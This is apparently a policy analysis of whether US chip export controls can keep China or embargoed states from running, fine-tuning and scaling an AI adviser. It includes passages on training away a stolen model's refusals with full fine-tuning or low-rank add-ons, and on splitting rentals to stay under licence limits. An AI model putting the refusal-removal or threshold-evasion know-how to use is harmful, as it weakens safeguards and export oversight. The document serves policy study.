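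Running an advanced model takes far less computing power than the limit allows. Sixteen H200s have a combined TPP of 253,312, about 2 percent of the limit. To stop restricted customers from running such a model at all, BIS would have had to set the limit about 50 times lower, and data centres would then have needed licences to serve many ordinary small businesses. ChinaTalk reports that BIS expects only about a hundred more licence applications a year, which suggests BIS had large arrangements in mind.

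WilmerHale calls the new threshold "notably low", and ChinaTalk describes it as a very small cluster's worth of computing. A BIS rule published in January 2025 would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence. In May 2025 BIS advised exporters to look closely at data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts. H200s at the new threshold would draw about 1 megawatt, which is still nearly 50 times what an adviser's two servers draw.

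### What ended with the AI Diffusion Rule

The November rule also repealed BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which was issued in the last days of the Biden administration. The Diffusion Rule would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere, with easier terms for allies, and it also covered the weights of some closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, which never took practical effect.

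The Diffusion Rule had an exception for small orders, called Low Processing Performance, which let a customer receive up to 26,900,000 TPP a year without its supplier needing a licence. That is about 1,700 H100s, enough for more than a hundred copies of the sixteen-chip deployment. The exception did not cover arms-embargoed countries, so its repeal took nothing away from China or Russia. The exception shows that the officials who wrote the most ambitious chip control so far were willing to let customers in most of the world receive this many chips without a licence.

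BIS has now tightened its rules for five countries where it sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence, even for small orders. American companies there are exempt if their suppliers report the shipments every month. So a ministry in Singapore or Brazil that wants two servers of H200s for its own adviser now needs American permission. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain approved buyers, but BIS's summary of the rule names only the five countries.

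### Which deployments would need a licence?

The table applies the November limit to the deployments estimated earlier, counting every chip as an H200. It covers only chips rented in foreign data centres. A supplier would need a licence to ship the chips for any of these deployments to China.

| Deployment | H200s | Aggregate TPP | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk, two servers | 16 | 0.25 million | 2% |
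| Desk, with a complete second copy | 32 | 0.51 million | 4% |
| Desk, model five times larger | 56 | 0.89 million | 7% |
| Council, with input | 61 | 0.97 million | 8% |
| Council, with input, model five times larger | 300 | 4.7 million | 40% |
| Search, output only | 760 | 12.03 million | 100% |
| Search, with input | 1,300 | 20.6 million | 172% |

Search needs almost exactly the limit if the chips only write, and more than the limit if they also read. The close match is a coincidence, and the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. A customer might also split this workload between unconnected data centres, each below 12 million, since agents can play out different versions of a negotiation independently. But BIS might treat the sites as linked if a program kept moving tasks between them.

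The rules on renting can reach small deployments. BIS now says that its 2023 licence requirement for chips exported "for an entity" headquartered in a restricted country always applied to some remote customers. On this interpretation, it applies if the customer bought the chips, directly or indirectly, or if it uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. Neither test has a minimum TPP. Suppose a Chinese company arranged for a Malaysian operator to install twenty H200s and rented sixteen of them. The company would meet the second test, and the chips' supplier would have needed a licence. If the company instead rented sixteen chips in a data centre with ten thousand, it would not meet this second test. Small customers therefore have a reason to use large data centres, where they would also attract less attention.

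The November rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips that stay in the country are not exports. A Chinese company can therefore rent chips in Virginia without anyone needing a licence under this rule. ChinaTalk expects BIS to address this. Renting chips there could help a company that wants to train a model, but a rival government would be very unlikely to put stolen weights and its cabinet's secrets in an American data centre.

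Secrecy would also lead the leaders of a rival state to prefer their own servers in their own building to chips rented in other countries. The strictest part of the law applies to those servers, with no minimum quantity. Renting suits work that reveals less, such as a search through invented scenarios, but that work is also the most likely to exceed 12 million TPP. The November rule therefore restricts a rival's search and training much more than it restricts advice.

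The rule may also change. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and WilmerHale doubts that the agency has the power to impose all of it. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it explicit authority over cloud services, but Congress has not passed it. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier rentals significant but contestable. A successful challenge would reopen the rental market for large customers but would not affect the licence requirement for shipping chips to China, which rests on the ordinary power to control goods.

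### Governments and armed forces as customers

The licence requirement for chips shipped to a restricted country depends on the destination and applies to every buyer, including a prime minister's office, although most descriptions of the November rule refer only to companies. A supplier needs a licence to ship to a ministry in Beijing, just as it does to ship to a bank there.

For rented chips, the wording could affect whether the rule covers a government. BIS's summary of the new rule uses "companies", but its background section and the 2023 requirement use "entity", which fits a ministry better. It would be odd for BIS to restrict a Chinese retailer but not the Chinese state, since its stated concern is military and intelligence use. A government would probably rent through a state-owned company or a front company anyway, and the checks on ownership and control cover both. A sixteen-chip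 rental would still not exceed the limit.

Other sections of the export regulations also require licences for many goods going to military users in China, Russia and several other countries. The definition of a military user includes the armed services, the national police, government intelligence organisations and anyone whose work is meant to support military uses. It does not mention a head of government's office or civilian ministries. Americans and American companies also need a licence to provide any service that they know may benefit a military intelligence body in these countries, however little computing is involved.

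An American cloud company would therefore need a licence to knowingly rent sixteen H200s to Chinese military intelligence. The limit in the November rule would not stop it from renting them to a civilian office that advises the premier, if the chips were a small part of a large data centre in Europe. It is less clear whether the rental would be allowed if the office asked its AI adviser about a war, since the work might then count as support for a military use. That restriction would apply only if the cloud company knew about the work, and a customer renting two servers has little reason to tell the company what it asks the adviser.

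## Can export controls deny a use that needs few chips?

Export controls cannot deny China an adviser that runs on sixteen H200s, or even one that needs a few hundred. China has very probably made or legally bought chips equivalent to more than 900,000 H100s, and no new rule can take them back. But a poor state under embargo could struggle to get sixteen chips and to replace them when they fail.

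### A test from the 1990s

American officials faced a similar question in 1995, when they had to decide which computers were powerful enough to keep from rivals. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study for the US government, argued that controlling computers makes sense only if some problem important to national security requires a powerful computer, some rival can use the solution, and governments can keep such computers from that rival.

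Whether a control can deny a particular use then depends on two quantities. It can do so only if

R > A,

where R is the least computing power the use requires and A is the computing power the rival can get whatever the control does. If A is larger, the control may still cost the rival money and time, but the rival can do the work.

Goodman and colleagues put A at 4,000 to 5,000 million operations a second in mid-1995 and expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997. They found a group of military research uses that needed at least about 7,000, and a group of military operations, including battlefield surveillance, that needed at least about 10,000. Controls could therefore still deny these uses, though some for only a year or two.

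To find R, they asked engineers how small a computer could do the job in a useful time. A computer that takes a week to break a code has little value if the message matters only for a day. In AI, as in other computing, R for a fixed problem tends to fall as software improves, though engineers with faster computers usually take on bigger problems.

The government relied on the study when it loosened the controls in 1996, and Congress's auditors, the GAO, objected. GAO's *Export Controls* found that the study lacked evidence that the computers were uncontrollable and had not assessed how rivals could use them for military purposes. A 1998 follow-up from the same Stanford centre, CISAC's *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, kept the three conditions and examined whether they still held. The auditors' criticism does not refute the inequality,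 but anyone who claims A is large has to count what the rival can actually get.

The 1995 study mostly compared single machines, so ten weak computers did not count as one strong one. AI chips have to be counted by their combined capacity, because the operator of a model can link them to hold the weights and divide users' questions among them. Goodman and colleagues warned that the controls could collapse if the industry turned to uncontrollable building blocks that buyers could combine into powerful systems. Buyers can combine AI servers this way, but the servers are easier to control than the ordinary computers of the 1990s because far fewer companies make the chips.

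### Why controls worked against the Soviet Union

From 1949 the United States and its allies coordinated export restrictions on the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. Goodman and colleagues judged the policy "effective beyond reasonable expectations" for the most powerful computers. They knew of few cases in which a hostile country secretly acquired and used a Western supercomputer.

Supercomputers were easy to monitor. Each cost tens of millions of dollars, and very few companies made them. When the United States and Japan agreed on joint controls in 1984, their list had only about ten models. A seller could also accept conditions such as 24-hour surveillance of the machine after delivery. Some Western computers reached the Soviet Union legally, including several that the Ford administration let Control Data Corporation sell to the oil and gas industries.

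By the mid-1980s manufacturers around the world were making millions of personal computers, and in January 1985 the Commerce Department stopped trying to control the simplest models, such as IBM's PC-XT.

An AI server resembles both. It is expensive, and Nvidia designs most of the chips. But Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, estimates that Nvidia sold 4.5 million AI chips in 2025, and sixteen chips are only about 1/280,000 of that total. CoCom's success is good evidence that governments can keep a rival from getting a large share of a rare product, but much weaker evidence that they can block access to a tiny share of a common one.

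Even the successful controls did not stop the Soviet Union from building nuclear weapons and submarines. But they could make the design work slower or cruder, which still had some value for the United States.

### How many chips China has

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026) is the most complete public count of China's computing power. It converts every chip into H100-equivalents by dividing the chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of an H100.

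| Source of chips | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chips rented in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

A second ChinaTalk author independently estimated how much computing China's AI companies would need for the models they train and serve, and reached nearly the same total. A reader of the article also pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025, which allows a rough check. If that figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk counts inside China.

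Chinese companies' legal purchases include about 198,000 A100s before the controls of October 2022, about 237,000 H800s and A800s (A100s with similarly slowed links) in the following year, and then about 1.5 million H20s before April 2025.

The H20s add only 224,000 H100-equivalents because that unit measures arithmetic speed, and the H20 is slow at arithmetic. But ChinaTalk notes that an H20 is arguably better than an H100 for running models. Each H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory, so three servers with eight H20s each can hold Kimi K3, and 1.5 million H20s could hold about 62,000 copies of it.

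Huawei makes most of the Chinese chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100s, after 800,000 in 2025. Much of this output has depended on foreign parts, especially high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign memory in 2026, but Chinese factories should supply enough high-bandwidth memory that year for about 240,000 of Huawei's new Ascend 950DT chips. Huawei is making another 750,000 chips with a slower kind of memory.

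People who want to keep the controls often compare these numbers with Nvidia's. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that even if Huawei made two million chips in 2026, which is a high assumption, it would have only about 4 percent of Nvidia's total computing power. This comparison matters for a race to train models or serve hundreds of millions of customers, but for an adviser, Huawei's output should be compared with the few dozen chips that the council workload needs.

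### Smuggled chips and enforcement

Smuggling is harder to measure than legal sales or factory output. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents reached China this way by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The paper averages two estimates, one based on court cases and news reports about chips that left legitimate supply chains, and the other on the number of sellers in China and the size of their orders.

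Public allegations of smuggling alone add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Courts have not ruled on most of them, and some of the chips may never have arrived. But reporters and investigators must have missed some smuggling. Epoch AI assumes that they detected between 10 and 80 percent of it, which explains much of the range. In September, Epoch AI also found trade records consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips passing through Malaysia, according to its *Geopolitics of AI*.

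Better enforcement could greatly reduce these totals without affecting an adviser. The Washington think tank CNAS (2023) described the ideal result as tens or hundreds of smuggled chips a year, well below what a single AI company needs. Tens of chips would be enough for the desk workload, and hundreds for the council.

### The H200s in Hong Kong

ChinaTalk's count leaves out the H200s that the United States began to license in 2026. About 600,000 of them are in Hong Kong because Beijing has not yet let them into mainland China, according to two people quoted in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large Chinese internet companies have each received about 10,000.

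On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China, but did not explain why. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of them to China in the previous quarter. That sum includes chips other than the H200, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Even if the whole sum had gone towards the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, each would have cost $4,000, a small fraction of the market price. Most of the stockpile must therefore have come from earlier sales or from other sellers.

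Nvidia's halt stops new deliveries but does not affect the chips in Hong Kong, which Beijing is keeping out of the mainland. Chinese officials want companies to run their models on Chinese chips and save the H200s for training. A Chinese leader who wanted sixteen H200s for his office would need only his own government's permission.

Chinese companies have turned to a weaker Nvidia graphics card that complies with the export rules. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million, according to CNA.

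### Applying the test to China

A strict test should count only chips that export controls can no longer affect. That excludes smuggled chips, rented chips and the H200s in Hong Kong. It leaves the foreign chips that China bought legally and the chips it made. At the low ends of ChinaTalk's ranges, they come to

395,000 + 560,000 = 955,000 H100-equivalents.

An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent. The desk workload needs 16 H200s, or about one in 60,000 of these chips. The council needs 61 if it also reads, or one in 16,000. Search needs 1,300, or one in 730. With a model five times larger than Kimi K3, search would take 6,600 chips, still only one in 145.

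Inefficient software would not change the result either. Running the council on the Hugging Face user's slow set-up would take about 2,500 H200s, or one in 380.

Export controls would have to eliminate nearly all of China's computing power to deny it this adviser. If China never got another chip and a tenth of its remaining chips failed every year, it would still have enough to run the council for about 90 years. China's leaders would want a newer model long before then, though, and a model much bigger than K3 might not run well on old chips.

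The search could become large enough for the limit on chips to matter. Running a million agents instead of ten thousand would use about a seventh of the 955,000 chips. The government would have to take that computing power from companies that need it to train models and serve customers. Export controls could make that choice harder, even if they could not prevent the search.

Controls might also deny China speed. As Goodman and colleagues found with codebreaking, a deadline can increase the computing power a job needs. An answer that takes K3 at least 20 minutes on sixteen H200s takes about a minute on a cabinet of 72 GB300s, which the United States does not license for export to China.

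China has some of Nvidia's newer chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in about 280,000 chips in 2025, roughly half of them from the Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300. Most of these were probably in ordinary eight-chip servers, which link their chips much less closely than a 72-chip cabinet does. Huawei also sells large linked systems, but nobody has published a comparable test of K3 on one. Fast answers are therefore the only feature of a small adviser that export controls may still be restricting.

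### From the country's chips to the leader's office

Before a leader's office can use chips that are in the country, the government has to claim them, keep them in a secure place and make the model run on them. It also has to replace those that fail. If f is the share of A that the leadership can claim and use, controls can deny it the adviser only if R > f × A. For the council, f would have to be below 0.0064 percent.

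Beijing can easily claim chips from companies, since it already decides which ones may import H200s. Some of these companies have each received 10,000 H200s, and sixteen chips would be 0.16% of that.

Chinese military purchase records include orders as small as this use would need. *Silicon Twist*, a report from Georgetown University's CSET, examined 66,000 purchase records that Chinese military units and state defence companies published in 2020. It found 24 contracts for a total of 97 AI chips, an average of four per contract. Nearly all the chips were American designs. CSET concluded that bans on particular buyers were unlikely to keep chips from the military, because regulators could not track so many suppliers or so many small purchases.

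Later records include larger orders. In May 2025 a military research laboratory asked for sixteen H100s to run two models, with 70 billion and 32 billion parameters, for research on electromagnetic and infrared signatures. McFaul and Bresnick describe this request in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* and say that most of the orders they reviewed were for chips on the buyer's own premises. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, which is too little for K3 but far more than those two models need.

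WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) draws on more than 3,800 military and government records from 2019 to 2025. WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese companies, found 177 records that name the A100 and 58 that name the H100. The largest contract, at about $55 million, was for a 474-server cluster for the National University of Defense Technology. Even with one AI chip per server, the cluster would have several times as many chips as the council needs.

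The military also rents computing time inside China. WireScreen describes one agreement worth about $2.8 million. At $2 an hour per chip, the rate in DeepSeek's accounts, that would rent about 160 chips for a year.

The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* cautions that the records of chip requests do not show whether controlled chips reached the military. WireScreen also found failed tenders and supplier shortages, so the controls did cause trouble. But a military laboratory has to compete for its chips and justify the expense, whereas a head of government can order someone to hand them over. An AI adviser to the leadership would probably not appear in public purchase records.

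Chinese leaders might hesitate to trust American chips with their secrets. Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that the Chinese military "simply can't rely" on them for this reason. McFaul and Bresnick answer that the military keeps asking for them anyway. If the leaders insisted on Chinese chips, they could still use some of the 650,000 Ascend 910Cs that ChinaTalk counts. Each has 128 gigabytes of memory, so sixteen could hold K3.

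Epoch AI considers Huawei's software far less mature than Nvidia's, and ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese chips deliver their advertised performance. Based on Huawei's own measurements, the council needs about 47 Ascend 910Cs, including the chips for reading. If the chips ran at a tenth of that speed, it would need 470, or about one in 1,400 of those in China. Engineers would still have to get K3 working on them, which could take weeks or months, but only once.

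Repairs should not be a serious obstacle for China. Nvidia does not service smuggled chips, and ChinaTalk considers it an open question how well other engineers can repair them. A company with 10,000 chips in one cluster has to deal with failures constantly, but if a tenth of chips fail each year, an office with 24 would lose only two or three and could replace them from the country's stock.

The secure site is also easy to provide. Two servers fit in one room, and a government that handles secret intelligence already has guarded rooms and staff with security clearance.

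### States with few chips of their own

The counts by ChinaTalk, CNAS and Epoch AI cover only China, so A is largely a guess for North Korea or Iran. Neither country has a chip producer like Huawei or large internet companies that have spent a decade buying chips. Their leaders would depend on foreign chips obtained despite the embargo, or on help from another government.

The cost would not stop them from running a small adviser. CNA reports that by the end of October sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan, about $900,000, for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier. At this price, two servers for the desk would cost about $1.8 million and eight for the council about $7.2 million. A government that builds ballistic missiles can afford either, even at several times the price.

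The embargo would have to keep a state from getting even the 16 chips the desk needs. CNAS (2025) describes a single order for China of servers with 2,400 H100s, 150 times that number. If the authorities caught nine of every ten chips on their way to the state, it would still get 16 for every 160 it tried to buy. It could also try again after each failure, and one success would give it a working adviser.

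The state would find it harder than China does to keep that adviser running. If a tenth of chips fail each year, a system of exactly sixteen will lose one about every seven or eight months, and K3 will then stop until the chip is replaced. A third server would solve this for another $900,000, but the state would have to get that past the embargo too. The controls could therefore make the adviser unreliable even if they failed to stop the state from setting it up.

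A state with fewer chips could use a smaller model. DeepSeek's V3 can run on one server with eight H200s, and a single H200 can hold a model with 70 billion parameters at one byte per parameter. Goodman and colleagues allowed for this when they wrote that a control is worthwhile if the rival can otherwise solve its problem only in a "severely degraded" form. It is unknown whether advice from V3 is severely degraded compared with advice from K3. If V3 is good enough, the embargo has to prevent the state from getting even one such server.

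A friendly government could also supply chips or run the model in its own data centre. But if North Korea or Iran used a model run by China or Russia, it would give up the secrecy and control it would have with its own servers. That loss may deter it more than the price of servers would.

The state also has to be able to use what the computer produces. Goodman and colleagues gave the example of a country that can design an advanced fighter on a supercomputer but lacks the factories to build it. An adviser also needs information about the other side, and a state with few satellites and few intercepted communications has less to give it. North Korea's leaders could still ask for help with a negotiating position, but an assessment of what the American cabinet intends would be less useful to them.

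An embargo has a much better chance of preventing search. Search needs 1,300 chips, which would cost about $147 million at the October price and draw about 1.8 megawatts. If a tenth failed each year, the state would have to bring in 130 replacements annually, eight times as many chips as the desk needs in total.

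## Do fine-tuning and reading intelligence need more chips than giving advice?

With sixteen H200s, an embargoed state could run a model that a company had trained for its own customers. The state would probably want to adapt the model, and could do much of that work on the same chips. Retraining every weight of Kimi K3 takes about 320 H200s, but only for an hour or two. Reading intelligence in bulk would take 4,500 to 8,100 H200s if K3 read a billion documents a day, or a few hundred if a small model first picked out the promising documents.

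### Why a rival would adapt the model

The simplest reason to fine-tune a model is language. A model usually works best in the languages most common in its training data, so it may write stiff Korean or miss what a set phrase means in a North Korean communiqué.

An adviser also has to know military doctrine, the official principles by which armed forces plan and fight. *Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)* (2026) describes GIPFEL-I, a system that compares 336 doctrine documents to find contradictions between them. Its developers report that it gets 73 percent of yes-or-no forecasts right a year ahead, compared with 68 percent for experts, and that its accuracy falls to 59 percent five years ahead. To measure how much adapting the model to doctrine helped, one would have to give an ordinary model the same documents and questions.

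The model's training data also doesn't include the state's secret files, such as intercepts, diplomatic cables and records of what the state offered in earlier negotiations.

Finally, a rival may want to remove another state's assumptions from a model. Developers train models to refuse some requests and to answer political questions in certain ways. Moonshot AI ran several models on 80 coding tasks, some of them about cybersecurity. Claude Fable 5 refused one and switched to a fallback on 13, and ten set off GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguard. A thief who took only the weights would not face safeguards that run as separate programs, but would still have to train away the refusals in the model.

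Subtler assumptions, such as treating one country's reading of a treaty as the neutral one, are harder to find. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a paper from the San Francisco company Essential AI, notes that developers of open-weight models rarely disclose what is in their training data, so a government usually can't look up where an assumption came from. It has to ask the model many questions and correct the answers it dislikes, and it may not think to ask one that would reveal the assumption.

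### Supplying documents with the question

The method that needs the least computing power does not change the model's weights. When a minister asks a question, a program finds relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question.

To find text relevant to a question, engineers first divide the archive into short passages. A small model converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The model converts the question in the same way, and a search program picks the passages whose lists are closest to the question's.

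Suppose the program adds 100,000 tokens of documents to each of the desk's 1,000 daily questions, or 100 million extra tokens a day. If DeepSeek's reading speed scales to K3 as before, one H200 would process about 1,430 new tokens a second and finish in 19 hours. The sixteen chips that hold the model have enough spare capacity for this.

This method suits secret files particularly well. Staff can add a cable minutes after it arrives, and the program can withhold documents from users who lack clearance for them. If engineers instead trained the model on the same cables, any user might be able to extract their contents.

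But the model can use only the text the program finds. K3 accepts about a million tokens at a time, enough for ten files of 100,000 tokens each, so most of a large archive is always left out. Supplying documents also does little to change how the model tends to respond. Staff can instruct it to follow national doctrine, but it may revert to its original assumptions in a long conversation.

### Training a small add-on

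To change habits, engineers can train a small set of extra weights. Most of a model's weights are in matrices, which are large tables of numbers. In low-rank adaptation, an engineer leaves a table W as it is and trains two thin tables, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W. The model then computes with

W + BA.

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The engineer chooses a small r, often around 16, and trains r × (d + k) numbers instead of d × k. K3 represents each token as 7,168 numbers between layers. A 7,168 by 7,168 table has 51 million weights, while its add-on with r = 16 has 229,376, less than half a percent as many.

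The saving matters because training needs much more memory per weight than inference. A common method uses about 16 bytes for each weight it changes. Two bytes hold the weight, two hold the gradient (the direction and size of the change that would reduce the model's error), and four hold a more precise copy of the weight. The other eight hold two running averages that keep the changes steady. The model's original weights don't change, so they can stay in K3's compressed 4-bit format.

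An engineer who attached add-ons to four such tables in each of K3's 93 layers would train 85 million weights, and their training state would take up 1.4 gigabytes. Add-ons for every expert would have about 26 billion weights and need 420 gigabytes, because the experts contain nearly all of K3's weights. Sixteen H200s have about 700 gigabytes left after loading the model, but training also has to store intermediate results for each document, so a third server would be sensible for the larger set of add-ons.

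An add-on of 85 million weights is a file of about 170 megabytes. A government could make one for the foreign ministry and another for the general staff, and run both on a single copy of K3. An add-on this small can change the model's style, its vocabulary or how readily it refuses requests, but it probably can't hold a large body of new facts. If the government later acquires a different model, its engineers will have to train the add-ons again.

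### Retraining every weight

In full fine-tuning, every weight can change. For K3 the training state is

2.8 trillion × 16 bytes ≈ 45 terabytes,

which fills 318 H200s, or forty servers of eight. Intermediate results need still more memory. Engineers can reduce the total by storing the running averages less precisely, or by keeping some of the state in the servers' ordinary memory, which slows the training down.

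The arithmetic is small by comparison. A billion tokens is about 750 million words, as much as 10,000 books. Training on them takes

6 × 104 billion × 1 billion ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

At 40 percent of the chips' peak speed, that takes about 440 H200-hours. The 320 chips that hold the training state would finish in under an hour and a half, and at $2 an hour per chip the computing would cost less than $900. An add-on needs somewhat less arithmetic, because the chips don't have to calculate changes to the original weights. Even at 4 percent of peak speed, sixteen H200s would train an add-on on a billion tokens in about eleven days.

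China could easily lend its leaders 320 chips for an afternoon, since it has at least 955,000 H100-equivalents that controls can't affect. If the training files were not secret, a Chinese company could also rent 320 chips abroad, because that is only 42 percent of the November limit. A state under embargo would find it hard to smuggle in 320 H200s, which is twenty times as many chips as the adviser itself needs and would cost about $36 million at the October price.

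That state could retrain a smaller model instead. A model with 70 billion parameters needs 1.1 terabytes of memory for its training state, so two servers of H200s are enough. Grossman and Goldman argue that smaller specialised models often do as well as large ones in their own field if the data are good. In their example from cybersecurity, small models found some of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic's Mythos model had found. The argument may not hold for an adviser, whose job is much broader than finding software flaws.

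Moonshot AI trained K3 to tolerate 4-bit weights from the fine-tuning stage onward. A state that retrained the released weights at higher precision would have to repeat that training, or the model might be worse than the original once compressed back to 4 bits. The state would also have to check that training on military texts had not damaged the model's other abilities.

Moonshot has made some of this easier by publishing three pieces of its training software with Kimi K3's weights, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. Someone who stole a closed model's weights would have to write equivalent software or steal that too.

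### Practice on the state's own tasks

Fine-tuning on documents teaches a model to produce similar text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a scoring program grades the attempts, and training makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a stage in which Moonshot used this method to improve K3's predecessor through interaction with real and synthetic environments. A government might have K3 practise negotiating against a simulated opponent, or predicting a rival's past decisions using only the information available before they were made.

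The computing power goes into the attempts. Suppose engineers write 10,000 tasks, and K3 makes 64 attempts at each, writing 20,000 tokens per attempt, or 12.8 billion tokens in all. Writing them takes about 5,400 H200-hours at the speed estimated earlier, and training on them takes another 5,600. The total of 11,000 H200-hours is 25 times as much as fine-tuning on a billion tokens takes. If each attempt is as long as one of the council's investigations, 2 million tokens, the total rises to 1.1 million H200-hours.

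Published figures for computing time are also high. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that turning its V3 model into R1 took 147,000 H800-hours, nearly all of them for reinforcement learning. Because K3 has more active parameters, the same training would take about 410,000 H800-hours, or 54 days on 320 chips. DeepSeek trained R1 mainly on mathematics and code, where each attempt at a problem is one long piece of text.

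Interactive tasks cost more per attempt. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. One run through the private test games cost between $17,000 and $50,000, depending on the settings, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. At the lowest price, 64 attempts at every game would cost $1.1 million before any training. A state that ran the model on its own chips would pay less, but it would still need enough chip time for the same number of attempts.

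| Method | H200s needed at once | Example | H200-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying documents | 16 | Desk, 100,000 tokens per question | 19 a day |
| Add-on | 16–24 | 1 billion tokens | under 440, if efficient |
| Full fine-tuning | 320 | 1 billion tokens | 440 |
| Reinforcement learning | about 340 | 640,000 attempts of 20,000 tokens | 11,000 |
| Reinforcement learning | about 340 | 640,000 attempts of 2 million tokens | 1.1 million |

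The 340 chips for reinforcement learning hold the training state and a second copy of the model that writes the attempts. Engineers could train an add-on instead, which would cut the number of chips to about forty, but forty chips would take more than three years to complete the 1.1 million H200-hours of work.

Scoring K3's answers during training may be a bigger obstacle for a government than getting chips, and a state could use a million chip-hours on training and still end up with a worse adviser. No program can check a negotiating position the way it checks code. If another model does the scoring, K3 may learn to write whatever that model scores highly, which could make its advice more persuasive without making it better. Forecasts of past events do have correct answers, but the outcomes may already be in K3's training data.

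### Reading a billion documents a day

An adviser is more useful if it knows what the state's intelligence services have collected, and no human staff can read all of that. Kruus, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *Governing Automated Strategic Intelligence*, expect AI to take over much of this work. They imagine a country of "CIA analysts in a data-center" that combines satellite images, phone-location records, social media and documents in one system that officials can question. They argue that military and economic competition between states will increasingly depend on the capability and cost of their best models.

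Kruus and colleagues also ran what they call a preliminary study of how much current models help with such analysis, and they set out the kinds of factual question these systems could answer. People in the intelligence services have similar hopes. *Emergent Intelligence* (Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen, 2025), a paper in the CIA's journal, proposes new methods that rely on AI's ability to combine large and varied datasets. The paper says these methods need substantial further advances and calls for research to begin now.

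The reading workload, which like the others is an assumption, is a billion documents a day at 1,000 tokens each. These might be messages, transcripts of calls, news articles and posts. The total is a trillion tokens a day, 500 times the council's. At a billion documents a day, reading the 23.6 billion documents in Essential AI's collection of web pages would take 24 days.

A chip reads text faster than it writes it, because it can process all the tokens of a document together and use each weight it loads from memory for many tokens. The reading workload comes to 11.6 million tokens a second. At 1,430 tokens a second per chip, a speed scaled from DeepSeek's figures, that requires about 8,100 H200s.

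Better software could bring that down to about 4,500. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) measured reading speed separately from writing speed and recorded 57,674 tokens a second on a server of eight H100s, 1.8 times DeepSeek's speed. Its prompts were 1,000 tokens long, the length assumed here. Even if every H200 ran at its peak speed on 8-bit numbers, the workload would still need about 1,200 of them.

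These estimates cover only reading. If K3 wrote 500 tokens of reasoning per document, the writing would take another 8,800 chips. An intelligence service would therefore have good reason to use a different model that can answer in one word for the first reading.

Unlike giving advice, reading in bulk depends mainly on arithmetic speed, which the US rules measure. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) reports that a server of eight H20s read 16,500 tokens a second with prompts of 4,096 tokens. H100s read about 50,000 at that length. At the H20 rate, reading a billion documents would take about 16,000 chips.

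China still has enough chips for this. Those 16,000 chips are about 1 percent of the H20s that its companies bought, and 8,100 H200s equal about 0.85 percent of the chips that controls can't affect. But the government would notice the computation used, because every 90 days, reading at this rate would take as much as training K3 did under the earlier assumption.

A state under embargo would pay about $900 million for 8,100 H200s, which would draw 11 megawatts. Renting that many abroad would be more than ten times the November limit. But such a state probably collects far fewer than a billion documents a day. If it collected a million, K3 could read them all on about eight chips running around the clock. In principle, the state's sixteen H200s could do that at night if its engineers matched DeepSeek's efficiency.

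### Filtering the documents first

Most intercepted messages would not interest a head of government, so an intelligence service can save a lot of computing power by sorting them with a small model and giving K3 only the promising ones. *Essential-Web v1.0* shows how small a model can do sorting at this scale. Essential AI had a model with 32 billion parameters label a sample of web pages by subject, type and quality, then trained a model with half a billion parameters to produce the same labels. The small model's agreement with other annotators was within 3 percent of the large model's.

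The small model labelled all 23.6 billion documents in about 90,000 chip-hours on AMD's MI300X, or a week on 512 chips. At that speed, labelling a billion documents a day would take about 160 MI300Xs. It would take roughly 210 H200s, because an MI300X has about a third more peak arithmetic speed than an H200. K3 uses about 200 times as much arithmetic per token as the small model, but needs only about 40 times as many chips to read the same text, because small models use a chip's arithmetic capacity less efficiently.

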